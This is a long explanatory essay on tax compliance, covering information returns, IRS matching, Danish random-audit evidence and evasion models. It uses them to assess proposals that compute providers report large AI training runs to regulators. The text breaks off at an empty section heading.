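# Third-party reporting and self-reporting: what tax compliance can teach the oversight of AI compute

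## How third-party reporting works, and what it would mean for AI training

In third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer reports the taxpayer's income to the tax authority. An employer reports the wages it paid, and a bank reports the interest it credited. The taxpayer still files a tax return, which is a self-report, so the authority can compare two reports of the same income. If a gardener is paid in cash, no third party reports the income, so the authority learns of it only if the gardener declares it or an auditor happens to find it.

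Taxpayers are far more likely to underreport income that third parties do not report, such as income from sole proprietorships, rents and royalties, according to McDermott (2023), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service. For wages, which third parties do report, *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal-policy group, puts misreporting at 1 percent in 2014–2016. Random audits in Denmark found a similarly large difference between the two kinds of income.

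Some researchers want a comparable second source for artificial intelligence. Governments learn about the largest AI models mostly from the companies that build them. Those companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and many rent it. The suppliers could record how much each customer uses and report the largest users.

### A wage, an interest payment and some cash

Suppose that a nurse earns $60,000 from a hospital, $400 in interest from a bank and $5,000 in cash from weekend tutoring.

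The hospital must file a Form W-2, the US wage statement, with the Social Security Administration by January 31 of the following year. The nurse gets a copy. The agency keeps workers' earnings records and shares the W-2 data with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, according to its staff manual (Social Security Administration, 2025). The bank files a Form 1099-INT directly with the IRS. According to the IRS's *A guide to information returns*, banks generally must file once interest reaches $10, and the form is due to the nurse by January 31 and to the IRS by February 28. Under US tax law, such forms are called information returns because they report a payment but don't come with any tax, and nobody files one for the tutoring.

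In spring the nurse files a tax return that lists the wage but leaves out the interest and the tutoring. The IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income* describes what happens next. An automated system compares the information returns with the tax return, a step called matching, and picks out the $400 of interest the bank reported. A tax examiner then looks at the case. If the discrepancy is real, the IRS sends the nurse a notice, the CP2000, which shows the amount on the return beside the amount the payer reported, names the payer and proposes a change to the tax. The nurse has 30 days to agree or to send documents that show the bank's figure is wrong. If the nurse doesn't answer, the IRS issues a statutory notice of deficiency, the formal step towards collecting the money. A mismatch can also end in a refund.

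The tutoring never comes up. The system had nothing to compare it with.

Matching also requires a tax return. If the nurse doesn't file one, the IRS can prepare a substitute return from the hospital's and the bank's forms and assess tax on that. It closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal 2025, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026), although only 161,908 of them involved a notice to the taxpayer. So a third-party report still has some value when the self-report is missing, but the authority has to do more of the work.

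The two agencies also check the hospital's reporting. The hospital files payroll tax returns with the IRS, usually every quarter, and the agencies compare the totals on those returns with the W-2s. If the wages on the W-2s fall noticeably short, they ask the hospital to explain. A reporting scheme for AI would need some version of this check on the reporter.

### Reporting, withholding and audit

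Besides reporting the nurse's wages, the hospital withholds income tax, meaning it deducts the tax from each paycheck and sends it to the government before paying the nurse. The bank ordinarily pays the interest in full and only reports it. The IRS counts about $1.95 trillion of individual income tax withheld in fiscal 2025, compared with $984 billion that individuals paid directly.

In a release on its projections for 2022, which rest largely on audits of tax years 2014–2016, the IRS states that compliance is higher where third parties report income and higher still where they also withhold tax. The 1 percent figure for wages therefore reflects both reporting and withholding. A company that rents out computing power has no tax to withhold, so bank interest is a closer comparison than wages.

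In an audit, an examiner reviews a particular return, asks for records and may look into matters that no third party has reported, including the tutoring. A CP2000 is not part of this process, and the IRS's *Here's what taxpayers should know if they get a notice* says the notice "isn't a formal audit notification".

The IRS closes fewer audits than matching cases, but the average audit involves much more money. The agency's *Compliance presence*, a summary of its enforcement work, lists 497,621 audits closed in fiscal 2025, with $26.8 billion in recommended additional tax. Matching produced 987,460 closed cases and $5.9 billion in assessments. The two sums are not quite comparable, since one is recommended and the other assessed. Matching took staff time equal to 1,428 full-time positions and produced roughly $4 million in assessments per position, so it is clearly cheap for what it brings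 in.

Third-party reporting is cheap for the IRS partly because others pay to collect the data. The IRS received 4.47 billion information returns in fiscal 2025, about 27 for every individual tax return. The total includes forms on mortgage interest and retirement accounts as well as income. In 1995 it was 1.05 billion, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The Growth of Third-Party Tax Reporting to the Internal Revenue Service*. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects that the growth strains the agency and exposes private data. It cites an IRS contractor's leak of tax records to the press.

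The IRS seems to find more mismatches than it can pursue. Foodman CPAs & Advisors' *Understanding how IRS identifies and selects Individual Tax Returns*, an accounting firm's article that cites the IRS, reports about 25 million mismatches among some 150 million individual returns filed in 2017. The IRS closed fewer than a million cases in fiscal 2025, which suggests it pursues only a small fraction, though the years differ and many mismatches are presumably innocent. A regulator of large AI models would instead receive very few reports, and each would matter a good deal.

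### Training runs and compute providers

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets or adjusts those numbers by working through data. This computation is mostly multiplication and addition. A run's training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

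Few companies can assemble that many specialised chips, with the buildings, power, cooling and networks they need. A compute provider does this and sells access. The customer, here a developer, runs its own software on the provider's machines over the internet and pays by the hour for each chip. A company that sells only the use of a finished model is not a compute provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines the term to include technology companies that supply computing power to their own AI teams.

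Regulators who care about what a model can do have reason to count operations, because more computation typically means a more capable model and the amount is easy to measure, as Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The provider already tracks chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP without opening the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the hardware is hard to hide, that its owner can shut a customer out, and that a fairly small number of firms own most of it. Data and ideas have these properties to a lesser degree.

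Egan and Heim acknowledge, though, that compute is only loosely linked to danger. Some models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons need so little compute that they would go unreported. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold catches a smaller share of concerning models over time.

A regulator who counts compute has to set a reporting threshold, the AI counterpart of the bank's $10. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold then. Egan and Heim also wanted the threshold reviewed regularly, and they wanted providers to begin checks on a customer before its usage reached it.

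Such a threshold can become contentious, as one did in US tax reporting. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, covers the rule for payment platforms such as online marketplaces. Platforms had to report a seller only if the seller had more than $20,000 in payments and more than 200 transactions in a year. A 2021 law lowered the threshold to $600, but the IRS twice delayed full implementation, and a later law retroactively restored the old threshold.

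A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their deposits across accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect the same from developers, who could break a large project into smaller ones or spread it over several providers. They propose that providers share information to catch this, but note that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors.

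### What the researchers propose

Egan and Heim based their model on banking, where firms have long had to identify their customers. Above the threshold, a provider would establish who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, keep records of the compute it supplied or refused, watch for changes in usage, and report customers that fit a government list of "high-risk" profiles. A customer might fit because it appears on a US export-control list, because nobody can tell where its money comes from, or because it asks for far more compute than the current leading models needed.

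A third party with no stake in the outcome may not bother to report. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties, and the banks largely ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Heim and colleagues widened the scheme a year later and gave the provider four roles:

- As a securer, it protects models and data in its buildings from theft and sabotage.
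- As a record keeper, it retains basic information on customers and their usage.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, what kind of work is running and how much compute the work consumes.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty. They think the provider should often hold its records until an authority with legal power asks for them, but that regulators might require it to report a large training run without being asked. An information return for AI would amount to a standing duty to report every run above a threshold. That goes further than Egan and Heim's list of high-risk customers, and it is one of several options for Heim and colleagues. Governments have since written rules of their own and, in some cases, withdrawn them.

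Both papers allow for duties on the developer, and Heim and colleagues say explicitly that their scheme would complement such duties, not replace them. They argue that oversight based on self-reports "may not always be reliable" because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results, which is close to the reasoning used in tax. They also liken a regulator's request for a provider's records to a selective tax audit.

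Another of their examples is closer to matching. A developer tells the provider how it used its compute, perhaps for several small models that each fall under the threshold, and the provider compares this account with the usage it can observe and flags any inconsistency. In tax, the IRS makes the comparison instead, and neither the hospital nor the bank sees the nurse's return. Having the provider do it relies more on the provider's honesty, since a provider that wants to protect a good customer could quietly settle the discrepancy. A scheme in which both sides file with the regulator would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to be able to do the matching itself.

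The enforcer's role loosely resembles tax withholding. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold the compute for a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Similarly, an employer withholds tax before paying the worker. But the employer sends the government the tax itself, while the provider only ensures that the government has been notified.

The comparison between tax and AI training comes down to four pairings, and each carries an assumption.

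| | Tax | AI training | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under oversight | Earner | Developer | A developer responds to a second report much as an earner does |
| Who makes the third-party report | Employer or bank | Compute provider | The provider is independent of the developer, and providers together cover all large runs |
| What both sides report | Income | Training compute | The provider's business records measure it, and it tracks the risk that concerns the regulator |
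| What the report is matched against | Tax return | Developer's filing | The developer must file a figure for the same quantity |

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so each row needs its own test. Tax research can show how earners and reporters behave, but whether developers and compute providers resemble them depends on the law, the developers' record of disclosure, what the hardware lets a provider measure, and who owns the hardware.

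## Theory: why a second report makes people declare more

Most economic work on tax evasion builds on a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, which applied Gary Becker's theory of crime to tax. In the model, a person decides how much income to declare, knowing that the tax authority may find the rest. There are no employers or banks to report income, so the model fits the nurse's $5,000 of tutoring well but the nurse's wage badly. Later economists had to add the third party.

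### Hiding income as a gamble

In a common version of the model, the penalty is a multiple of the evaded tax. Let τ be the tax rate, p the probability that the authority finds the hidden income, and θ the penalty rate. Someone who hides a dollar of income saves τ in tax. If the authority finds the dollar, that person owes the τ after all, plus a penalty of θτ, so the expected cost of hiding it is p(1 + θ)τ. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, hides the dollar whenever this cost is below τ, that is, whenever

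p(1 + θ) < 1.

The tax rate cancels out, so only the chance of detection and the penalty rate matter. (Risk-averse people declare more than this, other things equal.)

Suppose the nurse pays tax at 20 percent, the penalty is 75 percent of the evaded tax, and the authority has a 1 percent chance of finding the tutoring money. Hiding it saves $1,000 but carries a 1 percent chance of having to pay $1,750, which is an expected cost of $17.50. Here p(1 + θ) is 0.0175, so the nurse hides the money.

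But the bank has reported the $400 of interest, so suppose matching finds it 90 percent of the time. Hiding the interest saves $80 and has an expected cost of 0.9 × $140, or $126. Now p(1 + θ) is 1.575, which is above 1, so the nurse declares the interest. The break-even probability of detection is 1/1.75, or about 57 percent. To get the same result for the tutoring income through penalties alone, with p still at 1 percent, a government would have to charge a penalty of more than 99 times the evaded tax.

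Audits are rare, yet most people pay their taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2009), the draft of a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2011, puts the Danish audit rate at 4.2 percent, and fines there are uncommon. The draft quotes a 1998 survey of the field by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, which concluded that the standard model "greatly over-predicts noncompliance". Many researchers inferred that social norms, guilt or patriotism make people unwilling to cheat.

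Kleven and colleagues accept that such motives may matter, but think the puzzle comes mostly from using the audit rate as p. Where a bank or employer has already reported the income, the chance of detection is far higher than the chance of an audit. They also mention a randomised experiment by Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) in which appeals to social norms and fairness had no effect on compliance.

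The two explanations imply different rules for AI. Developers' own filings may be nearly enough for oversight if companies mostly tell the truth because they think they should. But if they tell the truth because someone else has told the regulator, honest filing depends mainly on the compute provider's report.

### Adding the bank's report to the model

Kleven and colleagues change one thing in the standard model: p now depends on how much the person hides. Call the hidden amount e. The more someone hides, the more likely the authority is to suspect something or to come across evidence. The person stops hiding more at the point where

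p(e) × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1.

Here ε is the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when the hidden amount rises by 1 percent. The right-hand side is the gain from hiding one more dollar, measured in units of the tax on that dollar, and the left-hand side is the expected cost. The authority may find the extra dollar, and hiding it also makes the authority more likely to find everything the person had already hidden. The term ε accounts for this second part of the cost, and if it is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

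With a 1 percent chance of detection and a 75 percent penalty, the condition holds only if ε is about 56, which means that hiding 1 percent more income must raise the chance of detection by more than half. Ordinary audits are unlikely to produce such a steep rise, but a third-party report can.

A sensible evader first hides the income that the authority is least likely to find, which here is the tutoring income. As long as the nurse hides only that, p stays low. If the nurse also leaves out some of the interest, the tax return no longer matches the bank's report and p jumps towards 1. The nurse therefore does best to declare everything the bank and the hospital have reported, and perhaps a little more.

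The jump's effect depends on what the authority does next. In the model, an audit finds either everything or nothing. If leaving out the interest leads to such an audit 90 percent of the time, hiding it along with the other income saves the nurse another $80 in tax but raises the expected cost from $17.50 to $1,701. US matching is much milder because the notice to the nurse concerns only the interest. The nurse still has reason to declare the interest, as the $126 calculation showed, but less reason to fear that the other income will be found.

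The model predicts that a country where third parties report most income will have little evasion overall, but a lot on the income they don't report. The Danish audits fit both predictions, with evasion rates of about 0.3 percent on third-party-reported income and 37 percent on self-reported income. Both predictions matter equally for AI. A provider's report would give a developer a strong reason to declare the runs that the provider can see, but little reason to be candid about other things, such as a worrying result in a safety test.

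### If the penalty is small, or nobody follows up

The example so far uses a penalty of 75 percent. In Denmark the tax authority can fine people for attempted fraud, but it rarely does, because honest mistakes and deliberate fraud are hard to tell apart. Most people caught in an audit pay only the tax they owed, plus interest if they postpone payment.

With no penalty (θ = 0), even a 90 percent chance of detection doesn't deter evasion in the simple formula, because p(1 + θ) is only 0.9. The nurse would gain $8 on average by hiding the bank interest. A penalty above about 11 percent would reverse this, and the nuisance of answering a letter from the tax authority probably would too. In the extended model, a nurse with untaxed tutoring income has a further reason to declare the interest, because omitting it could invite a full audit that uncovers the tutoring income. So even with a very good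 report, the result clearly depends on what the evader loses when caught.

It is harder to estimate what a developer loses if it is caught. A tax evader who is caught has to pay the tax owed plus a penalty. A developer that conceals a training run may gain several months without outside scrutiny, and a regulator that finds out later can't undo that. Suppose that concealment is worth $50 million to the developer and the largest possible fine is $10 million. Then the developer conceals the run even if detection is certain, unless it also fears for its reputation or expects the regulator to restrict the model. This is a reason for the provider to report before or during a large run, while the regulator can still intervene.

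The value of p is uncertain too. Kleven and colleagues put it close to 1 for third-party-reported income because systematic matching uncovers any discrepancy. But the IRS seems to pursue only about one in 25 of the discrepancies it finds. If it chose cases at random, p would be around 4 percent and we would expect people to hide their bank interest.

Taxpayers mostly don't underreport income that a third party has also reported, probably for a few reasons. The IRS presumably pursues the mismatches that look most worthwhile, and many people don't know how few it pursues. Lederman (2010), in *Reducing Information Gaps to Reduce the Tax Gap*, argues that the taxpayer's knowing the government has the information is as important as the information itself. A nurse with a bank account, for example, gets a copy of the form the bank sends to the IRS, and Danish taxpayers get a return that the authority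 has already filled in with third parties' figures.

A large developer would be harder to influence in this way, because its lawyers would soon learn whether the regulator ever asks about discrepancies. But a regulator that receives only a few dozen reports a year could look into every discrepancy, if it has staff who understand the reports.

### Why the employer doesn't join in the lie

All of this assumes that the third party's report is true. Yaniv pointed out in 1992 that if an employer and an employee can collude, third-party reporting can't help enforcement. If the hospital reported a wage of $40,000 instead of $60,000 and the nurse declared the same, matching the two reports would show no discrepancy, and the hospital and the nurse could share the $4,000 of tax they saved.

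In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015; final version in *Economica*, 2016) start from this case and ask why such agreements are hard to keep in large firms. They use an agency model, in which someone has to rely on others who have better information and their own interests. The government is at the top, firms are in the middle, and the people who earn income are at the bottom. With perfect information and binding promises, firms and employees would collude and nobody would break the agreement.

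Real firms can't manage this. A large firm needs accurate records to operate, such as payroll accounts and details of purchases and sales, and many employees see them. Any one of those employees can reveal the true figures, with the records as evidence. It might be someone who has fallen out with the boss, an honest new recruit, or a clerk who shows the tax inspector the wrong set of books by accident. If the government pays whistleblowers, an employee may also do it for the money, since firms can't make employees promise in advance to stay quiet.

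As a simplification, suppose that each of the n people who know about the false wages has a 1 percent chance of revealing them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.99^n, which rises with n.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reveals the truth |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 85 | 57% |
| 500 | 99% |

With a 75 percent penalty, collusion stops being profitable at about 85 people, even if the authority never audits anyone. The 1 percent is invented, and real people don't decide independently, because a scandal can prompt many of them to speak up at once and fear can silence them all. Still, the calculation shows why Kleven and colleagues expect third-party reporting to work in big firms even when penalties are low and audits are rare. Collusion can last in small firms and in firms that keep wages off the books, and tax researchers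 have found it there.

A profit-making employer has another reason to report wages in full. It normally deducts wages from its taxable profit, and it loses the deduction for any it hides. A compute provider is in a different position, because it is being asked to report on the developer that pays it.

Kleven and colleagues say their model extends easily to banks and their clients, which is the more useful case here. A bank has very little to gain by lying about one depositor's $400. A compute provider may get a large part of its revenue from one developer, so it would have much more to lose by upsetting that customer. Even if the provider has thousands of employees, perhaps only a small team could see what a particular customer used and recognise that the report to the government is wrong. The provider's bills would help, since understating a customer's chip-hours to the regulator while charging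 for all of them leaves evidence in both companies' accounts.

### Does the theory fit tax history?

Kleven and colleagues test their account against long-run tax data for 14 rich countries. Taxes typically came to less than 10 percent of national income until about a century ago, then rose steeply and levelled off at 35 to 50 percent. All of the growth came from what they call modern taxes, which rely on information from third parties, rather than from traditional taxes such as property taxes and customs duties. Comparing 72 countries in 2005, they also find that richer countries collect more in modern taxes but no more in traditional ones.

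This is consistent with their theory, but the evidence is fairly indirect. Large firms, good records, capable officials and public demand for spending all grew in the same period. Their modern group also includes value-added tax, which has no explicit system of third-party reports and relies on the paper trail between buyers and sellers.

The legal scholar Wei Cui has attacked the theory partly on this ground. According to Lederman and Dugan (2020), in *Information Matters in Tax Enforcement*, he argues that important modern taxes such as value-added tax don't involve information reporting, and that tax administration succeeds because business firms are places where people cooperate under the rule of law. If he is right, firms report accurately because they are generally law-abiding, and the comparison with a second source matters much less. His targets include the agency model and Lederman's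 earlier work, according to *New Paper on Tax Enforcement and Corporate Malfeasance*, a post on a tax-law blog.

Lederman and Dugan reply that governments do use third-party reports to enforce value-added tax, and that firms aren't inherently compliant. Their best evidence is that firms comply more when individuals report on them. If firms were inherently compliant, such reports should make little difference. This finding is also closer to the AI proposal than the nurse's wage, because in both cases the party being overseen is a company.

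### Reporting or refusing service

Long before the agency model, lawyers were asking when the state should hold one private party liable for another's misconduct. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) considers parties who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the wrongdoing, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client. He uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean legal liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it.

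A bank that reports the nurse's interest raises p, but it isn't a gatekeeper in this sense, because the nurse can still cheat. A compute provider acting as an enforcer, with a duty to refuse certain runs, would be one, because those runs can't go ahead on its machines without its cooperation. A duty to refuse is better suited than a duty to report to cases where a fine comes too late.

A duty to refuse service also burdens the provider more than a duty to report. A provider loses revenue when it refuses a customer, while a report takes only some staff time and may lose it some goodwill. Kraakman writes that this kind of liability raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other means of enforcement, and that in most settings it supplements efforts to deter the wrongdoer directly. The government would therefore need to penalize providers that failed in their duty to refuse customers,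 and it would still need rules for developers.

### Which reports are worth requiring

Third-party reports burden the people who file them, and some give the government very little information. Lederman proposes six factors for judging a reporting requirement. She argues that its effectiveness and efficiency vary with who reports, what they report, and how much they must include.

For example, US law was about to require brokers to report an investment's basis, roughly what the investor paid for it, and she expected this to be very valuable. If someone sells shares for $10,000, the tax depends on whether they cost $2,000 or $9,000. Without the basis, the report shows the IRS that a sale took place but not how much the seller gained.

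She expected much less from a rule requiring online auction sites such as eBay to report the gross receipts of their busiest sellers. A seller who takes in $10,000 may have paid $9,500 for the goods, and no one but the seller would know that. Even if the site reports the receipts accurately, the government can't tell the seller's profit. A seller can also declare the $10,000 and exaggerate the costs. Kleven and colleagues cite research from Ecuador suggesting that such offsetting adjustments limit what third-party information can achieve.

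Training compute has some of the same weakness as gross receipts, because it is only loosely linked to danger. The developer knows much more than the provider about what the finished model can do.

Lederman sees the least promise in proposals that require many scattered people to report, especially on those close to them. One such proposal would have required people who receive large gifts to report the gifts. These recipients are numerous, keep no business records of gifts, and are often the giver's children.

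Viswanathan (2018), in *Tax Compliance in a Decentralizing Economy*, argues that US tax compliance can't function without centralised intermediaries such as employers, banks and brokers, and worries about people bypassing them. Companies such as Uber disclaim the role of employer and the reporting duties that come with it, and cryptocurrencies let people pay each other without an intermediary. The law still requires people to declare the income, but the IRS has less to compare their returns with. A developer that builds its own data centre would similarly bypass the compute provider.

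He also describes a report that involves no payment to the taxpayer. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, foreign financial institutions must tell the IRS about assets that US taxpayers hold with them. So a third-party report can cover something other than income, as a report of computing use would.

### Five conditions for a useful second report

These works suggest five conditions under which a second report should make people more honest in the first. None of the works presents them as a list, and they are not Lederman's six factors.

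1. The reporter is independent of the person or company it reports on. Yaniv's point about collusion is the main support for this, along with Lederman's doubts about reports between people who are close. Kraakman's gatekeepers, too, are people who don't gain most from the misconduct.
2. The reporter takes the figure from records that it keeps for its own business. This comes from the agency model of Kleven and colleagues, where a firm can't easily falsify records that its staff need every day.
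3. The reports cover all of the activity. In the Danish paper, Kleven and colleagues predict heavy evasion wherever third-party reports stop, and Viswanathan describes how people move their business there.
4. The person or company under oversight files its own figure for the same quantity. Matching in the Danish model needs a tax return to compare with the bank's report.
5. The reported figure tracks what the regulator cares about. Lederman's contrast between brokers and auction sites supports this one.

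These conditions cover only the reports. An authority must also follow up mismatches and be able to impose a penalty large enough to matter, or p(1 + θ) stays low however good the reports are.

A weakness in one condition is sometimes tolerable if another condition holds strongly. A provider that belongs to the same company as the developer is not independent, but if hundreds of its employees see the usage records, hiding a large run would still be risky. A lack of coverage is harder to make up for, because accurate records at one provider contain no information about a run that took place elsewhere.

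## Random tax audits: how much goes undeclared with and without a second report

Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look suspicious, so the results overstate how much people hide in general. To measure that, an authority has to pick returns at random and examine them thoroughly.

### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

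The first-year audits measure how much people hide, and the second year shows how they react to enforcement. Audits and letters were assigned at random, so if one group then declares more than another, the audit or the letter is very likely the cause.

The working paper gives evasion rates of 0.3 percent for third-party-reported income and 37 percent for self-reported income. These rates are the share of income that people should have declared and didn't, as far as the auditors could tell. The abstract of the 2011 article gives no percentages but describes the first rate as "close to zero" and the second as "substantial".

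Out of every 1,000 kroner that Danes in the study earned, third parties reported about 950, and people hid roughly 3 of those. They hid 18 or 19 of the other 50, which brings the total to about 21 kroner, or 2 percent. Almost nine-tenths of the evasion therefore came from the small part of income that no third party reported. Someone who saw only the overall rate of 2 percent might conclude that Danes are unusually honest.

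In the second year, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income than people who hadn't. The letters also raised self-reported income. Neither the audits nor the letters affected third-party-reported income, as we would expect if people were already declaring nearly all of it.

The study also asked whether higher tax rates lead to more evasion. In the simplest version of the gamble, the tax rate cancels out, so it has no effect on the decision to evade. The Danish tax schedule has large kinks, income levels where the rate on the next krone jumps, which give people a reason to keep their taxable income just below them. People can do this by hiding income, or legally by working less or claiming more deductions. Kleven and colleagues found that higher rates did increase evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with the legal responses. Similarly, a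 developer close to a reporting threshold may be more likely to make its training run smaller than to lie about its size, though the analogy with a tax kink is loose.

### Unable or unwilling?

Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes comply mostly because they are unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. If honesty explained why only 0.3 percent of third-party-reported income goes undeclared, people should also declare nearly all the income that only they know about, but they hide more than a third of it.

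One could object that these are partly different people. Most employees have little self-reported income, while a self-employed builder may have a lot, and perhaps less honest people go into that kind of work. The letters help to answer this, because the letters went out at random. Someone who declares more after a threat probably wasn't declaring everything out of conviction before. (A letter might also make a careless person more careful, so the response isn't all deterred cheating.)

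"Unable" is a bit strong, because a Danish employee can still claim to have earned less than the employer reported, but will probably get caught. The return also arrives already filled in, so an employee who does nothing declares the right amount. The 0.3 percent figure may therefore be low partly because of inertia as well as fear of detection, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

This matters for AI because a developer would presumably write its own filing from scratch. To get the full Danish effect, a regulator could first send the developer the compute provider's figure to confirm or correct. This would also show the developer that the regulator has the figure. But the developer would then know which runs the provider had missed, and the regulator could no longer see what the developer declares unprompted.

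### American audits, by how much third parties report

The US evidence comes from estimates of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. For individual income tax, the IRS bases these estimates on random audits. GAO groups the results for tax years 2014–2016 by how much third parties report about each type of income. The net misreporting rates below are the income people understated minus the income they overstated, as a share of what they should have reported.

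| What third parties do | Examples | Net misreporting rate, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Report and withhold tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Report substantially, without withholding | Interest, dividends | 6% |
| Report in part | Capital gains | 15% |
| Report little or nothing | Sole proprietors, farms, rents, royalties | 55% |

In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson uses the top and bottom rows to show how strongly information reporting and compliance are correlated. Johnson used to run the IRS research division that produces the estimates.

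For AI, the 6 percent row is more useful, since it covers income without withholding. Misreporting there is still only about a ninth of the rate in the bottom row, but it is well above the Danish 0.3 percent, although the Danish figure also covers wages. The IRS pursues only some of its mismatches and doesn't send most people a completed return, which might explain part of the gap with Denmark.

The American 55 percent and the Danish 37 percent are not directly comparable, because the Danish rate counts only what auditors found, while the American rate also includes an estimate of what they missed. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), the agency makes this estimate with a statistical technique called detection controlled estimation. Roughly, the technique uses differences in how much examiners find on similar returns to estimate how much a typical examiner misses.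 The 55 percent is therefore partly the product of a model, and the gap between the two rates doesn't show that Americans are less honest than Danes.

### The projections for 2022

The gross tax gap for 2014–2016 averaged $496 billion a year, or 15 percent of the tax owed. For 2022 the IRS projects $696 billion, again 15 percent, and expects to collect $90 billion of that eventually. Understated tax on returns filed on time, where a second report should help most, makes up $539 billion of the 2022 total. Another $63 billion comes from people who didn't file on time, and $94 billion is tax that people declared correctly but paid late or not at all.

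When the IRS released these figures, it said the gap had grown about as fast as the economy and the share of tax paid on time had stayed at 85 percent. It attributed the increase to economic growth and changing sources of income, not to changes in people's behavior.

But the projections can't show whether behaviour changed, because the IRS mostly assumes that it didn't. For individuals, it assumes that people still misreport each line of the tax return, such as rental income, at the 2014–2016 rate. If declared rents have risen by 20 percent, the projected gap on rents rises by the same percentage.

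This method's estimate can even fall when evasion rises. Suppose landlords earn $100 million, declare $45 million and hide $55 million. A few years later they still earn $100 million but declare only $30 million, so they hide $70 million. Because declared rents have fallen by a third, the estimate of hidden rents also falls by a third, from $55 million to about $37 million.

The IRS calls these figures projections rather than estimates, and says they show the level of the gap if compliance hasn't changed. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) calls such projections "cruder" than the formal estimates. They are a reasonable guide to how much money is at stake, but they add nothing to the 2014–2016 evidence on how third-party reporting affects honesty.

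A newer official estimate, for tax year 2023, was due in autumn 2025. Johnson writes that the IRS still lists it as delayed. Johnson also reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing how much of the gap is "addressable". EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) still gives the 2022 projection as the latest, citing the net gap that remains after late payments and enforcement.

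GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) is more recent but estimates only fraud, so it can't replace the misreporting rates in the table, which include honest mistakes. Using data from 2018 to 2024, it estimates that the federal government loses $116 billion to $304 billion a year to tax fraud. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* puts this at about 2 to 6 percent of the tax owed. The range is wide because GAO had to simulate undetected fraud. Bisignano objects that GAO's definition of fraud includes ordinary noncompliance.

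The delay is unfortunate because US enforcement has changed a lot since 2022. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* covers an August 2026 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS had 17,517 people working on audits and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. It opened about 43,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025, 26 percent fewer than the year before.

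In the Danish results, more audits made people declare more self-reported income but left third-party-reported income unchanged. This suggests that with fewer audits, people should declare less business income but about the same wages. Total federal tax receipts rose by 4.2 percent in fiscal 2025, but this is weak evidence either way, because a growing economy raises receipts and employers withhold much of the tax before workers could hide any income. New random audits would be a much better test.

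### Income types differ in more than reporting

The Danish study randomised audits and letters, but neither it nor the American audits randomised which income third parties report. So neither the Danish gap, between 0.3 and 37 percent, nor the American one, between 6 and 55 percent, is purely the effect of a second report.

Wages are also easy to declare, because the nurse copies one number from a form. To declare the tutoring income correctly, the nurse has to keep a record of every lesson and work out which costs are deductible. An honest person can easily get this wrong, and the misreporting rate includes such mistakes as well as deliberate evasion. Cash is easier to hide than a bank transfer, whether or not a third party reports the payment. People who want to hide income may also choose work that lets them do so.

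Requiring third parties to report the nurse's tutoring payments would probably lower the misreporting rate, but there's no reason to think it would fall all the way from 55 percent to 6 percent. Studies of newly introduced reporting duties give a better estimate of the causal effect, since they compare the same kind of income before and after the duty takes effect.

The low figures also include only income that third parties actually reported, so they don't show that employers report all wages. If the hospital pays the nurse an extra $3,000 in cash and leaves it off the W-2, an auditor who finds the money counts it as income without a third-party report, and an auditor who misses it records the nurse as compliant.

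The same would be true of AI. Suppose compute providers report 20 large training runs and developers' filings agree with all 20. The regulator would know that developers are honest about runs it has already heard about, but not whether there were 20 large runs that year or 30.

### What auditors don't find

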